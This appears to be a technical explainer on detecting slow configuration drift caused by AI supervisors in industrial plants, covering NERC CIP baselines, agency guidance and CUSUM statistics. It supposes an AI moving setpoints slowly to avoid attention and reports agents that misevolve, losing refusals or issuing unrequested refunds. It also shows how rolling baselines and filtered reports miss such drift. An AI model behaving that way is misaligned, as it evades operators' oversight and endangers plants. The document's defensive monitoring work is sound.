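# Detecting drift in AI-controlled industrial plants: configuration baselines and integrity monitoring

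## How an AI controller can change a plant without changing its own weights

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, such as that in power stations, waterworks and chemical plants. Most of it follows fixed rules. Engineers write a control program, operators choose the targets, and the equipment holds them. In some plants, an AI system now chooses some of those targets. Developers can change the system's behaviour by retraining it, which alters its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input. But its behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, because the effects of its earlier decisions accumulate in stored targets, notes and the condition of the equipment, and these influence its later decisions. Comparing the model file with a saved copy would reveal retraining but not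 changes to the targets and notes.

Drift detection here means noticing such accumulated change and finding out whether it was justified and approved. The methods come mostly from industrial security and fault detection, where the cause of a problem is usually an intruder or a broken part. An AI system with permission to make changes doesn't fit either category well.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant in levels, using the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, also use this model in their guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). The lowest level contains the field devices, which are the sensors that measure the process and the actuators that act on it. Local controllers, chiefly programmable logic controllers (PLCs), are one level up. A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a fixed control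 program and drives actuators. The next level holds the supervisory software, with the screens on which operators watch the process and enter commands. The historian, a database that stores the plant's measurements, setpoints and events over time, is above that, at the level of the whole site. Business networks are at the top.

A control loop ties the lower levels together. As NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, the controller works out a correction from the measurement and a setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries the correction out. The setpoint is the target value that the loop tries to hold, for example 80 °C in a reactor. A common type of controller, the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), takes the error e, which is the setpoint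 minus the measurement, and computes its output u as

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The three PID terms respond to the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing. Their tuning values, Kp, Ki and Kd, determine how strongly and how quickly the loop reacts. With a high Kp, a small temperature shortfall opens a steam valve wide, while with a low Kp the reactor returns to temperature slowly. The setpoint mainly determines where the plant settles, and the tuning values mainly determine how it gets there. A change to either persists because the PLC applies the new value in every cycle until a person or program overwrites it.

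Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop supplying the setpoint of an inner one. According to NIST, the cycle times of these loops range from milliseconds to minutes. In a conventional plant, a human operator outside all the loops adjusts setpoints and parameters on a screen.

### Where an AI supervisor sits

An AI supervisor takes over part of that operator's job by choosing setpoints or operating modes for the conventional controllers beneath it. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes one built for a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, a program puts the current compositions, flows and feed conditions into a prompt for a large language model (LLM). The model returns a target composition for the top of the column and another for the bottom, along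 with a written reason. A rule-based check rejects targets that are physically impossible or in the wrong order, and a rate limiter restricts how fast an accepted target can take effect. The conventional controllers then adjust the flows, so "the LLM never touches actuators" (Rosenthal, 2026).

This separation guards against a single absurd command but protects much less against a long run of individually reasonable ones, because the underlying controller follows a setpoint from the AI exactly as it would follow one from an operator.

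AI systems control equipment in a few working installations. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a learned controller ran the chillers at a university and a commercial complex. Every five minutes it issued 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands. The building's own management system checked them for safety and could alter them before passing them on. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies this work as two live field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several of its reinforcement-learning agents "directly and autonomously" control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, the company reported 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam use.

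Language-model controllers have mostly been tested only in simulation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 15 papers on controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), and 12 of them reported tests in simulation only. The designs closely resemble one another. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), for instance, a model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five building zones over the next 75 minutes, applies only the first 15 minutes of the plan, and then plans again from fresh readings. Fixed rules take over whenever the model's output fails a range check.

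### Where past decisions persist

Persistent state is anything outside the model's weights that survives between decisions and affects later ones. A plant offers many places for it.

| Place | What an earlier decision leaves there | How it reaches a later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoints | A target that the controllers go on holding | The supervisor reads the present target and adjusts from it |
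| Tuning values | A faster or slower loop | The plant responds differently to the next setpoint |
| Alarm limits | A wider or narrower band without alarms | The supervisor sees fewer or more alarms |
| Operating notes | A written lesson or explanation | Staff or software place the note in a later prompt |
| Prompts | Feedback and instructions from earlier rounds | The model reads them before it answers |
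| Memory files | Past cases with their outcomes | The agent retrieves cases that resemble the present one |
| Retrained models | Predictions fitted to data from the AI's own control | The supervisor ranks its options by those predictions |
| The plant itself | Heat, stock levels, deposits, wear | Sensors report the altered state as the starting point |

The mechanism is easiest to see in the notation of Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, which treats a language model as a planner above PID loops. At time t the software builds a prompt

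p_t = Φ(x_t, f_t, R(K, x_t, f_t), h_t)

Here x_t is the state of the plant, f_t a description of any detected fault, R a search that fetches relevant facts from the plant's knowledge base K, and h_t the feedback on earlier proposals that a checking program rejected. The model then draws an action from π_θ(· | p_t), where θ stands for its weights. Holding θ constant fixes only the rule that turns prompts into actions. The prompt depends partly on what the model did before, because x_t is partly the result of earlier actions and h_t records earlier failures. K would also reflect the model's past behavior in any plant that let the AI write to its knowledge base. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion design whose agents have access to sensor and actuator data, batch logs, alarms and operating limits, so an altered limit or a log of the AI's own past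 commands would become direct input to its next plan.

The inventory should include tuning values because language models have begun to adjust them too. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) develops a system for this purpose. Retuning a loop may make the plant respond faster or more slowly from then on, even if every setpoint stays the same.

An AI controller's past decisions can also persist in the safety equipment. Rosenthal's column has a gate, a program that simulates each proposal 30 minutes ahead and blocks it if the simulation breaches a limit. The gate replaces a blocked proposal with the last target it accepted, so an earlier decision by the same AI becomes the safe default. This is sensible for a single bad proposal, but if accepted targets have been rising gradually for months, the default has risen too.

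Retraining is a borderline case because it does change weights. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller's prediction model every day on all the data collected so far, about 10,000 examples a month, including data from days when the controller was in charge. The same feedback can occur with a supervisor whose own weights never change, if it consults a separate forecasting model that learns from the supervisor's record.

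A controller's past actions can also affect its later decisions through the physical state of the equipment. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes LLM agents with write access to a real air-handling plant, where operating lessons stored as notes also changed the agents' answers once they were in the prompt. The temperature of the plant's test chamber responds to a change in the supply-air setpoint with a time constant of about three hours. If the chamber behaves as a simple first-order lag, about 37 percent of an old temperature offset remains three hours after the setpoint is restored, and about 14 percent after six. The temperature a controller reads during those hours therefore partly reflects its own earlier actions. Deposits in a heat exchanger or the ageing of a catalyst can last for months, and restoring a file does not undo them.

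### How a new normal forms

Suppose a reactor has an approved temperature target of 80 °C. An AI supervisor with fixed weights is allowed to move the target by up to 1 °C at a time. Its prompt includes a summary from the historian that gives the average temperature over the past 30 days, the product quality and the number of alarms.

1. A poor batch of feed arrives. The AI raises the target to 81 °C, the PLC opens the steam valve until the reactor gets there, and the product stays within specification. Most engineers would have done the same.
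2. The historian stores 81 °C at every logging interval, next to good quality figures and an empty alarm list. Unless someone designed a field for it, the database holds no mention that 81 °C was a temporary answer to poor feed.
3. The feed recovers. By now the 30-day average stands at 80.8 °C. The AI takes the summary as evidence that the plant runs well at about 81 °C, and leaves the target alone.
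4. Some weeks later another small disturbance comes along. The AI adds a degree, this time starting from 81 °C.

After four such rounds, the target has risen from the approved 80 °C to 84 °C. Each step stayed within the one-degree limit and looked small compared with the recent average, so only a comparison with the approved value reveals the full change. The damage, perhaps early catalyst wear, may not appear in any quality figure for a long time.

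The problem arises in the third step. The historian's record is accurate, but it covers only what the AI chose to do. It contains no recent data from running the reactor at 80 °C with good feed, so it cannot show that the higher target was unnecessary.

Researchers in machine learning know this problem from other fields. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a paper from 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020)

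*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's data that its own predictions or behaviour cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews the wider literature on predictions that alter what they predict. It opens with the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the rate strains the borrower, and the borrower defaults, which seems to prove the model right. Lending data also have the reactor's gap, because they show repayment only for loans the bank approved. Most cases in this literature concern people, so applying it to plants is an analogy, but a close one, because a controller is meant to change what it measures.

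Luo and colleagues avoided the gap incidentally. To measure energy savings fairly, they ran the AI and the conventional rule-based controller on alternate days at each site, so the record kept gaining data from a controller that the AI had not influenced. An operator who hands the plant over completely loses that comparison.

### Drift, adaptation and self-modification

Drift is cumulative change away from a baseline, whatever its cause. In the guidance from CISA and its partners, "AI model drift" has a narrower meaning, which is a model's loss of accuracy because new data differ from its training data. A plant can drift while the model stays accurate, as in the reactor example, where the AI's predictions are correct every week.

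Legitimate adaptation is drift that follows from an approved objective and a real change in plant, load, weather or feed. Raising the reactor to 81 °C during the spell of poor feed meets both conditions, but keeping it there after the feed has recovered does not, even though the historian records the same temperature on both days. Fybish and Susnjak make a related distinction between exogenous shifts, which arise outside the model, and endogenous shifts, which the model's deployment causes. The poor feed is an exogenous shift, and the controller's later treatment of 81 °C as normal is an endogenous one.

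Functional self-modification is a lasting change in how a controller behaves under the same outside conditions, caused by persistent state it left behind while its weights stayed the same. To show that this has happened, an investigator must first know that the weights did not change. Vyas and colleagues warn in their tutorial that providers may change a cloud-hosted model without notice, and they advise operators to use a fixed model version and log it with every decision.

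The last two categories, self-modification and legitimate adaptation, overlap. An AI that correctly notes that a valve sticks in cold weather, and later allows for it, has done both. An operator needs to find self-modification that cannot be justified by a real change in the plant or an approved objective.

These changes can happen without anyone intending them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful changes in agents that improve through their own experience, which nobody had planned and no attacker had caused. In one experiment, a coding agent summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With those summaries in its context, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, although its parameters had not changed. The paper also describes a customer-service agent that learns from its records that refunds go with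 good ratings and starts to offer refunds nobody has asked for. These are software and service tasks with models from 2025, so the figures don't show how often such changes would happen in a plant. But a plant controller can change in the same way, by learning to favour actions that go with an empty alarm list.

The reactor's climb to 84 °C could have several causes. A product analyser might read slightly lower each month, leading a supervisor that is working as intended to keep raising the temperature. The objective might be badly stated, for example by rewarding output and leaving out catalyst wear, so that 84 °C is the correct answer under that objective. Or the system might be pursuing an aim of its own and moving the target slowly enough to avoid attention. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* suggests how the last two can occur together: a learner may have an incentive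 to shift its own data but not act on it until a change in the training method leads it to. In each case the historian would show the same small upward steps from one authorised account, with good quality throughout. To tell the causes apart, an investigator has to check the analyser's calibration, the wording of the objective, and the prompts and memory available to the AI at each step.

### Four methods of detection

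A golden baseline is an approved, stored copy of a configuration that engineers compare with the running one. Here the comparison would show 84 °C where 80 °C was approved. Setpoint attestation, a term whose usage is not settled, means checking that a setpoint's value, its writer and the authority for the change all match a trusted record. In a historian audit, people or programs search the stored measurements, setpoints and events for changes without a matching cause, such as a target that stayed high after the feed recovered. Anomaly detection compares current measurements with a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It works poorly if engineers fitted the model to data from months when the reactor temperature was already climbing.

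## What the rules require operators to baseline and monitor

Some operators have to keep a golden baseline by law, for example under the rules for the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these rules as Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance, presents the standards as a mandatory minimum in its *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025).

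Rules and official guidance are good evidence of what operators must or should do, but only experiments and plant records can establish whether the checks catch a slow change by an AI controller.

NERC's standard on configuration changes, *CIP-010-5*, is meant "to prevent and detect unauthorized changes" to the computer systems that run the grid, but an AI supervisor's changes appear to be authorised.

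### The baseline cycle under version 4

Utilities rate each system as high, medium or low impact, based on how much its failure or misuse by an attacker would harm the grid. CIP-010 covers systems rated high or medium, except those that US and Canadian nuclear regulators oversee. It doesn't apply to ordinary chemical plants or waterworks, so it wouldn't cover the reactor whose target temperature crept from 80 °C to 84 °C.

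Version 4, NERC's *CIP-010-4*, is the one in force in October 2026. It sets up a cycle:

1. The utility records a baseline for each covered device, or for a group of devices. The baseline has five items: the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source applications, custom software, the network ports that are open, and the security patches.
2. Someone with authority approves each change to those items, and the utility documents it.
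3. Before the change, staff work out which security controls it might affect. Afterwards they verify that those controls still work.
4. The utility updates the baseline within 30 days of the change.
5. At least once every 35 days, the utility checks high-impact systems for departures from the baseline and investigates any that nobody authorised.

A power station with a medium rating must therefore keep a baseline and approve changes, but the 35-day check isn't compulsory there.

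NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains the five items and preserves the drafters' notes on earlier versions. The baseline includes applications that someone installed on purpose, so it leaves out a calculator that came with the operating system. Custom software includes scripts that a utility wrote for its own use. For a device without a separate operating system, such as a protective relay, the utility records the firmware. The drafters wanted software to do the monitoring but accepted that some devices can't support it.

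### How updating absorbs a series of approved steps

Engineers have to update the baseline, or every routine patch would show up as a deviation and staff would soon stop reading the reports. But each update also resets the reference against which the utility measures later changes.

Suppose an AI supervisor chooses steam temperatures in a high-impact system, and a script limits them to an approved maximum of 540 °C. The utility treats the script as custom software and includes it in the baseline. Every three months, the plant's records show good performance near the maximum, and an engineer approves a new version of the script that raises the maximum by one degree. The utility then updates the baseline, as the standard requires.

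Write b₀ for the original ceiling and c_k for the k-th approved change. Then

b_k = b_{k−1} + c_k

and after eight changes

b₈ − b₀ = c₁ + c₂ + … + c₈ = 8 °C

In those two years the utility runs the 35-day check at least 20 times. Each check compares the running script with the latest baseline, b_k, and finds either no difference or, in the weeks before an update, a difference with an approval on file. No one has to compute b₈ − b₀ at any point in the cycle. In change-detection terms, the baseline has become a rolling reference, which moves with the script it is supposed to measure.

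The approvals are still a safeguard, because a person saw each step and could have refused it, whereas in the reactor example the AI moved the target alone. But each engineer judged a one-degree change against recent data that the AI's own earlier choices had shaped. The total change of eight degrees might be legitimate adaptation, for instance if the station had replaced its steam pipes with a better alloy. To find out, someone would have to review the eight change records together and decide whether the reasons in them justify 548 °C.

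Audits don't necessarily prompt utilities to compare the current baseline with an old one. According to Texas RE's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Release Notes v10*, auditors working under version 4 ask for the baseline in production on a sampled date or for the most recent version. Either gives them one snapshot, but they would need an older one as well to measure the total change. Under version 5, utilities must keep evidence for three calendar years, although auditors can ask for proof of compliance back to the previous audit. If a climb is spread over five or six years, the original baseline may no longer exist by the end.

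A utility could close this gap at little cost by permanently keeping the first approved value and reporting at each review how far the current value is from it. Version 4 does not prevent this.

### What version 5 changes

Version 5 drops the phrase "baseline configuration". The drafters had virtual machines in mind, which are software copies of computers that a utility can create, clone or delete in minutes. Many virtual machines can start from one shared image file and pick up its latest patches each time. Under version 4, a utility would have to document each such event within 30 days, and the drafters concluded that this paperwork "is not a security objective". They expect many utilities to keep using baselines to detect unauthorised changes, but as one possible method among several.

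A utility must now authorise any change that alters the behaviour of a cyber security control serving CIP-005, on network perimeters, or CIP-007, on the security of individual systems. In the drafters' example, an administrator needs authorisation to change the rules for passwords, but a user does not need it to pick a new password. The utility defines which controls are in scope.

For high-impact systems, the utility must still look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. It has to monitor at least one security control in each of seven categories:

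- the configuration that decides which network ports and services are reachable
- the way virtual machines share processors and memory, where they share hardware
- the installation, removal and updating of operating systems, firmware, software and patches
- the configuration of protection against malicious code
- the configuration of security logs and alerts
- the methods by which users and programs prove their identity
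- the enabled or disabled status of accounts

Some of the seven would help with an AI supervisor. The monitoring should reveal whether an agent, or anyone using its account, switched off a security log or re-enabled a dormant account. But none of them would detect a higher temperature target.

Version 5 also includes a provision that matters more for AI. It lists "change records authorizing systems to automate changes" as an example of acceptable evidence, so a utility can approve an automated system once and have that approval cover every change the system makes. The drafters were thinking of programs that patch and repair virtual machines. The wording doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear whether auditors would accept a blanket approval for a learning or language-model controller.

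Approving an AI supervisor to make changes within set permissions would also weaken the monitoring, because the drafters allow tools that filter out authorised changes and report only the rest. Any change the AI made within those permissions would be left out of the report. Filtering makes sense for patches, since an approved patching program has a narrow task and staff can check its output against the vendor's list. But there is no such list for an AI supervisor, whose job is to choose the values.

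Older control equipment may be exempt from part of the monitoring for another reason. Version 5 requires it only "per system capability", which excuses a utility when the device can't do what the rule requires. NERC's example is a closed device with few configuration options that runs only on its firmware. In the drafters' reading, if the device can produce the relevant data, the utility must still check by hand. FERC worried that utilities could grant themselves this exception without having to report it. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), also known as Order No. 919, therefore directed NERC to write criteria for using the exception, make reporting mandatory and submit aggregated data every year.

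The same order, dated 19 March 2026, approved version 5 and ten other revised standards. They take effect on 1 July 2028, the date given in both ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) and IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), a schedule from Ontario's grid operator. This is the first day of the first calendar quarter that starts at least 24 months after the order's effective date, which Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives as 26 May 2026. The Troutman article derives 1 April 2028 for the standards, but that is less than 24 months after the order took effect. Utilities can switch early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, so the earliest opportunity is late November 2026.

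Utilities that stop keeping baselines may find it harder to reconstruct what happened. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that virtual environments may complicate forensic investigations. To trace a slow change, an investigator needs old states to compare, and after a virtual machine is deleted, only what the utility saved remains.

### Controller programs, relay settings and setpoints

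Neither version lists process setpoints or the settings of protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line or a generator when they sense a fault. It is less clear whether the versions cover PLC programs, so the entries for them below are an interpretation of the wording.

| Item | Version 4 baseline | Version 5 monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware of a relay or PLC | Included | Included in the software category |
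| The AI supervisor's own program | Included as installed software | Included in the software category |
| PLC control program | Arguably included as custom software | Uncertain |
| Relay settings | Not listed | Not listed |
| Process setpoints and tuning values | Not listed | Not listed |
| The AI's prompts and stored notes | Not listed | Not listed |

Under version 4, a control program that engineers wrote for one station resembles the drafters' description of custom software, which covers anything "developed for a specific task or function". Version 5's software category might also include it. But the version 5 requirement concerns changes that alter a cyber security control, and an engineer can rewrite the logic of a steam valve without changing a password rule or a network port. A utility could reasonably decide that such a change is out of scope, so version 5 may protect control logic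 less than version 4 does.

For an AI supervisor with fixed weights, the rules mostly cover the parts that stay the same. The utility would record the AI's software version and notice if someone replaced the software. It would not have to record the setpoints, tuning values and notes that can change the AI's behaviour, so these would be missing unless the utility added them voluntarily or kept them in a script, as in the steam example.

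Leaving setpoints out is practical because operators change many of them during a shift in response to load and weather, and requiring signed approval for each change would be unworkable. The drafters made a similar judgement about passwords, leaving individual values out of scope but covering the rules that govern them. The same approach in a plant would require approval to change the range within which an AI may choose setpoints, but not for its choices inside that range. This would limit how far the AI could move a setpoint but wouldn't help anyone notice a gradual drift towards the edge of the range.

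### A baseline of network traffic

CIP-015-1, a newer standard on monitoring inside a utility's networks, uses "baseline" in another sense. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) contrasts CIP-010-4, which requires a record of how each system is configured, with CIP-015-1, which introduces "behavioral baselining", or building a picture of normal activity on the network. An analyst then knows, for example, which computers usually send commands to a given PLC and how often, and can investigate when a new one starts.

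ReliabilityFirst and IESO both give 1 October 2028 as the effective date. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) requires control centres and their backups to comply first.

Traffic monitoring could help establish which program or person changed a given controller variable (write attribution). If an AI supervisor began writing to a controller outside its remit, the new connection would stand out. A drifting setpoint is harder to see this way, because an AI that writes a target every five minutes produces the same pattern of messages whether the target is 80 °C or 84 °C. An analyst would notice the drift only if the monitoring tool decoded the industrial protocol and stored the values, and if there were an approved value to compare them with.

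A traffic baseline drawn from recent weeks can also go stale, because it includes any habit that the AI has already acquired.

### Voluntary standards and advice on AI

Outside the grid, operators rely more on documents that are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. One is NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82). NERC's drafters refer utilities to another NIST document, SP 800-128, for advice on managing configurations with security in mind. The IEC 62443 series is an international set of standards for the security of industrial control systems. According to ISASecure, a certification programme for industrial products, certification under part 4-1 gives a utility assurance about how a supplier develops and supports its products. It does not assure the utility that a controller in a particular plant still matches its approved configuration.

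The most specific advice on AI comes from the joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It isn't legally binding, but it directly covers AI that acts on a plant. The agencies note that existing technical standards for AI mostly address ordinary business computing, so an operator can't simply adopt one for a plant.

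They advise operators to list their AI components and everything that depends on them, and to establish "a known good state or thresholds for safe behavior", so that staff know when to restore a system from a backup. This is close to a golden baseline, but broader than CIP-010 because it can include the condition of the process as well as the software. The choice between a state and thresholds matters for slow drift. In the reactor example, comparing the temperature with a stored state of 80 °C would reveal the climb, while checking it against a safe maximum of 90 °C would not. They don't specify who should approve the state or when a new one may replace it, so the baseline could be gradually updated in the same way as under CIP-010.

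The agencies recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI components with timestamps, and giving the AI an identity in the logs that differs from those of ordinary users and machines. In many plants a separate identity would be a real improvement, because if an AI writes setpoints through an account it shares with the control room, nobody can later tell its changes from the operators'. The logged inputs help explain why a change was made. For example, an investigator could see that the AI raised the target on a day when the feed was poor and kept it there when the feed was good. Evidence from operating plants is needed to show whether historian data can support such an audit in practice.

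The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Where an AI updates control logic, they recommend points at which a person must step in. A safety threshold, a reading from an independent sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger them. An independent sensor is especially useful for catching the analyser that reads slightly lower each month, one of the innocent causes of drift. A threshold would be less useful, because a controller that moves in small steps may stay below it for a long time.

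Their worked example of monitoring is a system that predicts when an industrial machine will need maintenance, which is an easier case than an AI supervisor. The system can read plant data but can't write any, and a statistical test looks for outliers in its predictions. Such a test is much better at catching a prediction that suddenly goes wrong than a target that rises by one degree every few weeks, since no single value is far from its neighbours.

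The agencies also recommend that operators continually update AI models with new plant data to make them more precise. When the AI controls the plant, those data include the results of its own choices, so an operator who follows this advice would need to keep the known good state separate from the data used for updating.

Finally, the agencies want every AI system to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger it when the AI's outputs become unsafe or its performance becomes too poor. In a slow drift, the quality figures may stay good, so the trigger might never fire. The fallback also has to reset the setpoints, because if an operator switches off the AI and leaves its last target in place, the PLC will keep holding the reactor at 84 °C.

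## What change-detection theory says about slow drift

A temperature target that rises by a degree every few weeks may never cross a safety limit, and no single reading looks unusual compared with the ones around it. Since the 1950s, statisticians have had a method to detect this kind of drift by adding up the small differences from the approved value. The theory behind the method predicts how long detection should take. It also shows that measurements alone can't always show whether a change was justified or approved.

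### Adding up small deviations

A residual is the difference between what a model of the plant predicts and what a sensor measures. The model can be a set of equations for a whole process or just one approved number. If engineers expect a reactor to run at 80 °C and the day's average is 80.3 °C, the residual is 0.3 °C.

The simplest test, called a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm whenever one residual exceeds a limit, usually three standard deviations of the ordinary noise. It detects a big jump at once but is slow to detect a small, lasting offset, because it evaluates each reading separately.

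The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. Page introduced it in 1954. The version that looks for upward changes is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − reference − k)

Here x(t) is the latest measurement and S starts at zero. The slack k is the deviation that the test ignores each time, so that ordinary noise doesn't build up in S. If low readings would take S below zero, it resets to zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. A mirror-image version tests for downward changes, and engineers often run both.

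*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting k to half the size of the shift engineers want to detect quickly. With k at half a standard deviation and h at five standard deviations, the two-sided CUSUM needs about 10 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a Shewhart chart needs about 44. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so many engineers use the two together.

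The tuning rule assumes that the engineer knows roughly how big the change will be, but nobody knows this for a drifting AI supervisor. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) compared several charts in simulation, including one that adjusts itself to the size of the shift, and found none that was best for every kind of change.

### False alarms against delay

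Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* gives published figures for h at four standard deviations, which can be compared with the textbook's figures for five. Both sets of figures are for two-sided tests with k at half a standard deviation.

| Average number of readings | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Between false alarms | 168 | 465 |
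| To detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | 26.6 | 38.0 |
| To detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| To detect a shift of 2 standard deviations | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The higher threshold almost triples the time between false alarms, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes only two more readings. In general, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it, according to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022).

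The delay also depends on how much evidence each reading adds. For a change that arrives all at once, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give the approximation

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / D

which becomes accurate when false alarms are very rare. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the distributions of the data are before and after the change. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the average moves by d, then D = d²/2σ². An offset half as large therefore adds a quarter of the evidence per reading and takes about four times as long to detect.

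A better test can't do much about this. When the distributions before and after the change are known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate, a result that Liang and colleagues credit to Moustakides.

Large plants need high thresholds because they have many loops. If a test on one loop gives a false alarm every 938 days on average, the same test on 500 loops gives one about every two days, and someone has to investigate each one. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, set the threshold partly by weighing the cost of needless searches against the cost of defective products. That calculation would undervalue early detection in cases like the reactor's, where product quality stays good while the catalyst wears.

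### Detecting a drift of 0.005 °C a day

Suppose ordinary noise gives a reactor's daily mean temperature a standard deviation of about 0.2 °C. From day 1, its true level also rises by 0.005 °C a day. An engineer sets k = 0.1 °C and h = 1.0 °C, the textbook settings for this much noise, and uses the approved 80 °C as a fixed reference.

Without the noise, the arithmetic is short. For the first 20 days the temperature is no more than 0.1 °C above the reference, so the slack absorbs all of it and S stays at zero. The excess over the slack is 0.005 °C on day 21, 0.010 °C on day 22, and so on. After n such days the total is

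S = 0.005 × n(n + 1)/2

This gives 0.95 on day 39 and 1.05 on day 40, when the alarm goes off. By then the reactor has warmed by 0.20 °C, about as much as one day's noise.

Noise makes the alarm come somewhat earlier on average, because warm days raise S but cold days can't lower it below zero. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists published delays for a slightly higher threshold of 5.62 standard deviations. When the drift is 0.01 standard deviations per reading, the average delay is 61.8 readings, compared with 84 calculated without noise. When the drift is 0.05, the average delay is 21.6 readings, compared with 25. The reactor's drift of 0.025 standard deviations a day falls between these two rates.

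An engineer investigating the alarm needs to know when the drift began. In the noise-free case, S was last at zero on day 20, almost three weeks after the drift began. The last zero is therefore a late estimate of the start, and a search of the change log should begin well before that date.

None of this is necessary for the setpoint itself, because a stored target has no noise. Subtracting 80 from 80.2 reveals the change on the first day. CUSUM is more useful for measured quantities, such as temperature, energy use or the time a loop takes to settle. These can change because of new tuning values or a faulty sensor even when every setpoint matches its baseline.

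### Fixed and rolling references

Now suppose the engineer replaces the fixed 80 °C with the mean of the previous seven days. The middle of that period is four days ago, so the reference trails the true level by 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 °C. The gap is the same a year later, because the reference climbs as fast as the reactor temperature. Since the gap is smaller than the slack of 0.1 °C, S would stay at zero if there were no noise.

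With noise, an alarm eventually comes, mostly by chance. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by Siegmund for the average number of readings until a one-sided test raises an alarm:

average run length = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / 2Δ²

In this formula Δ is the offset minus the slack and b is the threshold plus 1.166, all in standard deviations, so the threshold of five gives b = 6.166. With no drift, Δ = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the formula gives an average of about 938 days between false alarms. This is close to the one-sided figure of about 931 days implied by the textbook's two-sided figure of 465. With the drift, the visible offset of 0.02 °C is 0.1 standard deviations, so Δ = −0.4 and the average time to an alarm falls only to about 415 days.

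The reactor warms by 1.8 °C in the first year, nine times the daily noise. Anyone comparing the reading with the original 80 °C would notice immediately, but the test on the rolling reference is only about twice as likely to raise an alarm on a given day as it would be without drift.

These figures ignore the noise in the rolling mean. A run of warm days also raises that mean, which cancels part of the excess, so the real test would probably be even slower.

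The length of the averaging period matters a great deal, as the same calculation shows for other references:

| Reference | Visible offset | Average time to an alarm | Warming by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved value, fixed | Grows every day | About 40 days, ignoring noise | 0.20 °C |
| Mean of the previous 30 days | 0.078 °C | About 64 days | 0.3 °C |
| Mean of 7 days, ending 3 days ago | 0.03 °C | About 284 days | 1.4 °C |
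| Mean of the previous 7 days | 0.02 °C | About 415 days | 2.1 °C |

The 30-day figure is optimistic because it assumes that the reference already trails by the full amount on day 1. Still, a longer memory helps with a drift at this speed. A slower drift would produce a smaller offset and could go undetected even with the 30-day mean.

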